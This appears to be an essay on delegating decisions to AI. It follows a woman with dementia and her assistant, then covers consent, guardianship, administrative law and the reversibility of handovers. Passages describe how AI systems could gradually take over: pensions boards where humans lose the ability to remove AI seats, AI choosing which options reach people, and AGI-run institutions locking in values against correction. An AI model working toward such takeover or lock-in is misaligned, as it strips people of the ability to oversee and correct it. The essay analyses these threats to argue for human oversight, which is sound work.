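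Suppose a lapsed vegetarian has told her adviser that she wants to give up meat again. When a host offers her a meat dish, the adviser reminds her of this aim, and she replies that it isn't who she is. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be making excuses because the food smells good. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing a reference point the *Anchoring Problem*. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps the values she began with and may hold her to a self she has outgrown, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says now and may help her abandon a value whenever it is inconvenient.

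Lang's remedy, *co-reasoning*, is for the adviser and the user to work out together what happened. The adviser might ask what she felt when it reminded her, and why vegetarianism no longer seems right. If she says she never cared about it, the adviser's model of her was probably wrong, whereas "not any more" suggests a real change. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests weakness of will, while finding the old value foreign suggests that she has moved on. The adviser should ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. It must also give reasons for its own doubts, and if they still can't tell what happened, it should leave its models unchanged until they learn more.

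These signs can mislead. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery and feels guilty because he thinks he is doing wrong. An adviser that took his guilt as a sign of weakness might have urged him to turn Jim in. Lang also shares Leuenberger's worry that people may come to fit a machine's description of them. Even so, co-reasoning would have suited Ruth at 78. For a user who can argue back, it is better than either fixed rule because it includes her in deciding what she values.

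### When Ruth can no longer argue

At 82, Ruth can't do her part in Lang's test. The assistant reminds her that she always wanted the truth and asks why she now wants only good news. She doesn't remember ever wanting anything else, so she says she never did. Under the test, her answer suggests that the assistant's model of her is faulty, but the model is accurate and her memory has failed. If the assistant asks again, she may become upset or agree with whatever it suggested last. Lang leaves for future work the cases of people who have little insight into themselves or little capacity for long discussion.

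Lang's safeguards also stop being neutral. The changes that dementia brings are often sudden, large and hard for the person to explain, and Lang would have the adviser question such changes most. Because Ruth can't explain hers, the assistant leaves its models as they are and waits for a better conversation, which never comes. In effect it follows Dworkin's view, although nobody decided that it should. Programming it to accept whatever Ruth says would make it follow Dresser's view by default instead.

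Ruth's daughter could take over Ruth's part of the conversation, and she may need to do something like that to hold her mother in her identity. But she would then be reasoning about Ruth rather than with her. She might also prefer one version of her mother, perhaps the one who was easier to live with, or the one who still knew her name.

Jaworska's view seems the best guide because it lets Ruth's present attitudes count without treating every passing wish as a value. If Ruth brightens when her sister arrives, saves her a biscuit and frets when she is late, her daughter has good reason to let the visits continue, whatever Ruth said at 78 about an apology. Her wish for good news is harder to judge, because it might be a new value or she might just be frightened that afternoon. The daughter could look at how Ruth took the last piece of bad news, and whether she later asked after the person who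 had died.

The assistant can help with this if it keeps Ruth's old letters separate from her recent remarks, dates them, and reports both. If it merged them into a single profile of what Ruth wants, it would already have chosen between her earlier and recent wishes, and her daughter might never learn that there had been a choice.

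## Does consent settle the matter, and must a handover be reversible?

Ruth could try to spare her daughter from having to choose between Ruth's earlier and later wishes. At 78, while she still understands what she is signing, she could declare that the assistant's judgement replaces her own, whatever she says later. If nobody pressured her to sign, others at first seem to have no reason to object.

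### Freedom to give up freedom

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers an extreme version of such an agreement, a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He thinks courts are right not to enforce it, although he normally opposes interfering with people for their own good. His usual reason for leaving people alone is that a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who stays in a hard job keeps giving this evidence, but a slave doesn't, because he can't leave. The sale also gives up all his later liberty in one act. Mill denies that freedom includes being "free not to be free", so he thinks respect for liberty is no reason to uphold the sale.

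The libertarian Robert Nozick disagreed and thought a free system would let people sell themselves. *Voluntary Slavery*, a political philosophy paper, takes a position between the two. It argues that people have to find out by trial and error what sort of life suits them, and that some may guess correctly that they would do best under another's command. Because the guess may also be wrong, the paper would have courts enforce such contracts for a fixed term but not for life.

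Ruth's actual arrangement has no owner and no contract, and she can unplug the speaker. As long as she could stop and doesn't, her continuing is the kind of evidence Mill asks for. So his argument does not rule out a comfortable surrender of judgement, even a nearly complete one, if she can end it. It begins to apply once her staying is no longer evidence, perhaps because she has forgotten that she ever lived differently or could no longer manage to. The declaration would be worse than the gradual arrangement because it would require everyone to ignore her objections. A Ulysses contract does that too, but only until the episode ends.

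Mill thought his reasoning reached well beyond slavery. Apart from agreements about money, he doubted that any engagement should leave people no way out. But he added that someone who has encouraged others to plan around a promise owes them something on withdrawing. If Ruth's daughter took a job in another city because the assistant was managing so well, she could fairly ask for notice before Ruth cancelled the assistant, but not for a veto.

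In *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, Sneddon (2001) thinks Mill's argument rests on the wrong value. Sneddon distinguishes *shallow autonomy*, which is making the particular choices one wants to make, from *deep autonomy*, which is reflecting on what is worth wanting and directing one's life accordingly. A patient who lets a doctor run her treatment gives up some shallow autonomy but may gain deep autonomy, since good health helps her run her life. Selling oneself would mean giving up the right to deep autonomy itself. Sneddon argues that nobody can give up this right by choice, because it depends on having the capacity for such reflection, and signing a contract doesn't remove that capacity.

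Sneddon's account explains why Ruth may hand over her tariff and her pills but can't sign away her standing to object. It helps less with a slow handover, which might weaken the capacity as well. Sneddon limits the account to normal, mature adults and would judge other cases individually, so it covers Ruth much more clearly at 78 than at 82.

### Steps too small to refuse

Ruth agreed to the reminders, the groceries and the letters without signing anything, but nobody asked her about the combined handover. If she passed on 5% of her remaining decisions each month, no single month's change would trouble her, yet after two and a half years she would be making about a fifth of the decisions she started with.

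Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies policy at the American research organisation RAND, worries about the same pattern in governments. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he describes agency as the capacity that lets people pursue everything else they value. Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) proposes measuring the loss of agency by looking at *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. A coalition is minimal if it needs every member to settle the question.

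A hypothetical pensions board, for example, has five human members and decides by majority. It then gives seats to AI systems, one at a time.

| AI seats | Votes needed | People who must agree to decide without any AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | All 5 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | All 5 |
| 5 | 6 of 10 | They no longer can |

After the fifth seat, the people on the board can't remove the machines without a machine's vote. But when the members voted on it, the fifth seat would look much like the fourth, and they might approve it for the same good reasons. Moon and Boudreaux also describe a route that counting seats would miss, in which people keep every vote but AI systems choose which options reach them.

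Consent given in small steps isn't always worthless. People drift into careers and friendships without ever approving the whole, and most of them haven't been wronged. But they can usually look back at what has happened and change course. Ruth's daughter could give her the same chance by sitting down with her twice a year to review everything the assistant does, and asking whether she would agree to all of it if she were starting today.

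### Approval that the handover produces

Ruth might well say yes. By then she may believe she never liked writing letters, and she may be right. Or she may have stopped liking it because it became difficult. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences that change in this way *adaptive preferences*, like the fox's in the fable when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If the handover itself changed what Ruth wants, her approval is poor evidence that it was good for her.

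Dismissing every adapted preference would be a mistake. People who lose their sight often come to value other things, and nobody should tell them that their contentment is false. A woman who has made all her own decisions for sixty years may also overrate doing so because she is used to it. Relatives who learn to call Ruth's wishes "adapted" also have a ready excuse for overruling her.

A fairer test is to let Ruth try the alternative. She could spend a month writing to her sister by hand, with someone to help her find the words, and then say which she prefers. The first week would probably be unpleasant whichever was better for her, so her daughter should wait until the month is over to ask. If Ruth then went back to the assistant, her choice would mean much more than her earlier approval.

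### What people say they would delegate

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had already used AI (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each participant considered nine everyday scenarios from a set of 45, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

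Travel scored highest, at 2.40 on average, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51, and in 32% of those answers people wanted no AI at all. Opinions on money were split, with people wanting no automation in 19% of answers and full automation in 17%. Over the whole survey, people chose to hand over the entire task in only 15% of answers. On a five-point scale, respondents trusted an AI working alone less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a human and an AI together (3.43).

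People wanted more automation where they trusted the AI, expected to save money, or had used AI for that task before. They wanted less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Once the researchers controlled for such factors, how much a task affected a person's own long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference to how much automation they wanted. This is surprising if one expects people to instinctively resist the upper levels of handover, but the scenarios were mostly practical, and none dealt with who should decide what a person values.

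Wheeler and colleagues conclude from written answers that people often want an AI to do much of the work while a human keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an AI that found appointment times but asked before booking. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly included human approval, override or any similar control. Other respondents may have taken such control for granted, since they were asked only how they would like the AI to do the task. People who wanted no AI were not shown this question.

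The survey is useful to designers, but it can't show which handovers are permissible. The respondents were unusually comfortable with AI, and they were judging imagined agents that had never failed them. The link between earlier use and willingness to delegate might mean that willing people try AI first, or that using AI makes people more willing. If using AI makes people more willing, the answers are partly a product of the handover they are supposed to justify. Respondents also judged one task at a time, as Ruth did. Even if nearly everyone were happy to delegate their finances, that would give nobody authority over the few who refused.

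### Guardianship and support

If consent can become outdated, it matters whether people can withdraw it. *Guardianship*, which some American states call conservatorship, is a long-standing legal arrangement that is hard to leave. A judge finds an adult unable to manage and appoints someone else to decide about their money, their medical care or where they live. The person can usually ask the court to restore their rights. In 2018 the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, reported that people rarely use this process, and that nobody had reliable national figures on guardianship.

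Some of that rarity is expected, because many people under guardianship have dementia and will not recover. But guardianship also makes recovery hard to prove. Someone who has made no decisions for years has little evidence to show a judge, and her guardian may control the money she needs for a lawyer. The singer Britney Spears spent more than 13 years under a conservatorship in California, during which she recorded albums and performed for years in Las Vegas. In June 2021 she told the judge that she hadn't known she could petition to end it. The court ended it that November.

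By contrast, Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, states that disabled people have *legal capacity*, the standing to make decisions that the law recognises, on an equal basis with everyone else. Governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. In *supported decision-making*, a helper may explain a contract, set out the options or pass on what the person wants, but the person still makes the decision. Accepting help doesn't remove her rights, so she doesn't have to win them back. The convention also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and regular review by an independent body.

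Lawyers still disagree about how far support can replace guardianship. The UN committee that oversees the convention said in 2014 that governments should replace guardianship altogether, and that if nobody can find out what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Canada and Australia ratified the convention on the understanding that it still lets others decide for someone in some cases. They have a point about people in a coma or with very late dementia, because "supporting" them can in practice mean deciding for them.

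For most of Ruth's illness, though, support is the better model for an assistant. It could read the bank's letter aloud and explain it, and she would still decide whether to agree. The safeguard against conflicts of interest would be the hardest to meet, because the assistant's maker profits when Ruth uses it more.

The model also suggests that Ruth should be able to change the terms she wrote at 78 easily when she is taking authority back, but not when she is giving more away. If she tells the assistant to stop writing to her sister, it should stop that day, even if she can't say why. If she tells it to take over her savings, it should wait a week, ask her again and tell her daughter. Medicines need an exception because stopping them could kill her. If she refuses a pill, the assistant should alert her doctor, but it should not hide the pill in her food.

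### What legislatures ask of agencies

Legislatures have practice in handing power to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. Congress creates an agency because it lacks the expertise to regulate something like air pollution on its own. It then has to oversee experts whose work it doesn't fully understand and who may drift from their purpose.

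The first safeguard limits what Congress can hand over. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit about questions of major importance. Parliament could likewise require pensions software to pay every claim within ten days and keep errors below a set rate, while deciding for itself how much the young should pay to support the old. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, may need human design or close human direction.

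Other safeguards concern procedure. An agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons, not ones it made up afterwards. A court can check this even when it can't judge whether the decision was right. The agency must also announce a proposed rule and let the public comment, so that it can learn things it didn't know. Caputo applies these ideas to AI companies. For example, an AI might propose the level of risk at which a company has to run full safety tests, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal.

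This is the most practical of the three models for a ministry, because it assumes that the delegate knows more than the people overseeing it. It is weaker when the delegate is a machine, because a machine can produce a convincing reason for almost any decision. Caputo hopes that tools for examining an AI's inner workings will eventually reveal its real reasons better than anyone can discover an official's. Until they do, requiring reasons may mostly produce well-written explanations that don't show why the AI made its decision.

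Giving a person the last word does not remove the problem. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, China, the European Union, the United States and others have endorsed a right to have important automated decisions reviewed by a human who can change them. But Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, warns that human overseers easily end up approving whatever the system decides, especially when it is complex. A pensioner whose appeal goes to an official with 200 other cases that day has a formal right to review but little chance of a careful one.

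### Values that could last for millions of years

Congress can abolish an agency, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines whether machines could make a society's institutions and values so stable that nothing would ever remove them. It assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

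The values would first have to survive as information. Founders of states and religions have left texts, which can't settle questions the founders never imagined. A future government could instead store an artificial mind that understood its founders' aims, and consult it about new cases. Extra copies would protect it from damage. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most copies were corrupt would be about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and 1 in 100,000 with five.

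Machines that keep learning might still develop different goals. To prevent this, the government could restart an untouched copy of the original mind for each hard question, and use fresh copies to supervise those that had worked for years. It could even ban philosophical arguments that tended to change their values.

The government would also have to survive the dangers that have ended past regimes, such as foreign invasion, the death of a leader or soldiers changing sides. A government that already dominated the world and relied on machines that obeyed it would face none of these.

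Forethought is fairly confident about storage and defence, but less so about building machines with the intended values and keeping those values from drifting. Its claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. Nobody can test a forecast about a million years, but even a government that could resist correction for two centuries would be bad for everyone born under it, none of whom would have consented.

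Stability can also protect things worth keeping, such as basic rights. Forethought suggests that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This may not be enough to prevent lock-in, because Forethought counts a society's values as locked in when change has become very unlikely, whether or not anyone has the power to make it. A country could keep a constitutional right to dismiss its machines and still have its values locked in, with every citizen's approval, if it brought up generations who never thought of using that right.

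Forethought admits that the definition also covers a thoughtful society that has examined its values for centuries and remains open to argument. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether people still heard serious objections and could act on them.

### A legal way back

Even Bentham's Bulldog thinks an early handover should be reversible. He proposes a legal process, comparable to a constitutional convention, by which people could take back control. He adds that human rule can also be hard to undo, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods.

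The proposal is in tension with his argument that a human veto would make decisions worse. If people's judgment is too poor to overrule a single decision by a machine, it is odd to trust them to dismiss the machine altogether. He could reply that the two tasks differ, just as a patient who could never perform an operation may still notice that she is getting worse and change surgeons. That reply is reasonable where people can see the results, as they can when pensions arrive late.

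A harder problem is who would vote at the convention. If digital minds had the vote, as he hopes, they could easily outnumber the humans who wanted control back. If they deserved the vote, taking it away would also be a serious wrong. Humans could therefore use the convention to regain control only in the early years.

Machines might also return power themselves. The 2026 forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* imagines them concluding that the handover was a mistake, or finishing the emergency job that justified it. It therefore advises people not to dismantle their own institutions in the meantime. A reader replied that this is not enough, because the people in those institutions also have to stay in practice, which looks more wasteful as the machines perform better.

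### What it takes to reverse a handover

Spears's case shows that a person needs a right to end the arrangement and must know she has it. Mill described rulers for whom this right was useless. The Russian tsar, he wrote, could send any official to Siberia but could not govern without officials, who blocked his decrees by not carrying them out. Where only the bureaucracy knows how to run a country, even a revolution leaves it in place. So reversal also requires people who have kept the skill to do the work, and something to replace the machine while they take over. Because small steps and adapted preferences hide the loss, it also requires somebody who can notice when reversal is needed.

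| What reversal needs | For Ruth | For the pensions ministry |
|---|---|---|
| A retained right | She can stop any part of the arrangement by saying so, and someone reminds her of this | Parliament can withdraw the software's authority by an ordinary vote |
| Retained skill | She still writes some of her own letters | Staff decide a share of new cases from start to finish, without seeing the software's answer |
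| A working alternative | A carer could take over the shopping next week, and her letters exist on paper | A second system can send out payments, using records that don't depend on the first supplier |
| Someone able to notice | Her daughter visits often enough to see changes for herself | Auditors question pensioners directly and don't rely on the software's reports |

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. A test is more useful than a promise here because a reversal requires all four conditions to hold at once. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding when the ministry needed it, a reversal would succeed only about 41% of the time.

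Meeting the conditions costs money, and not every handover is worth the expense. Few people need to be able to go back to comparing electricity tariffs themselves, as long as they can change supplier. People also make permanent choices that nobody should forbid, such as having a child or donating a kidney. Those choices close off some options but leave people able to judge and direct the rest of their lives. The case for reversibility is strong where a handover would take away the means of finding and correcting mistakes, and strongest where a society makes that handover, because the society is also deciding for people who are not yet born.

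Ruth's illness will eventually make a full reversal impossible, whatever she signed. Her daughter can then hold the right to change the arrangement on Ruth's behalf, but the daughter needs the other three conditions as much as Ruth did.
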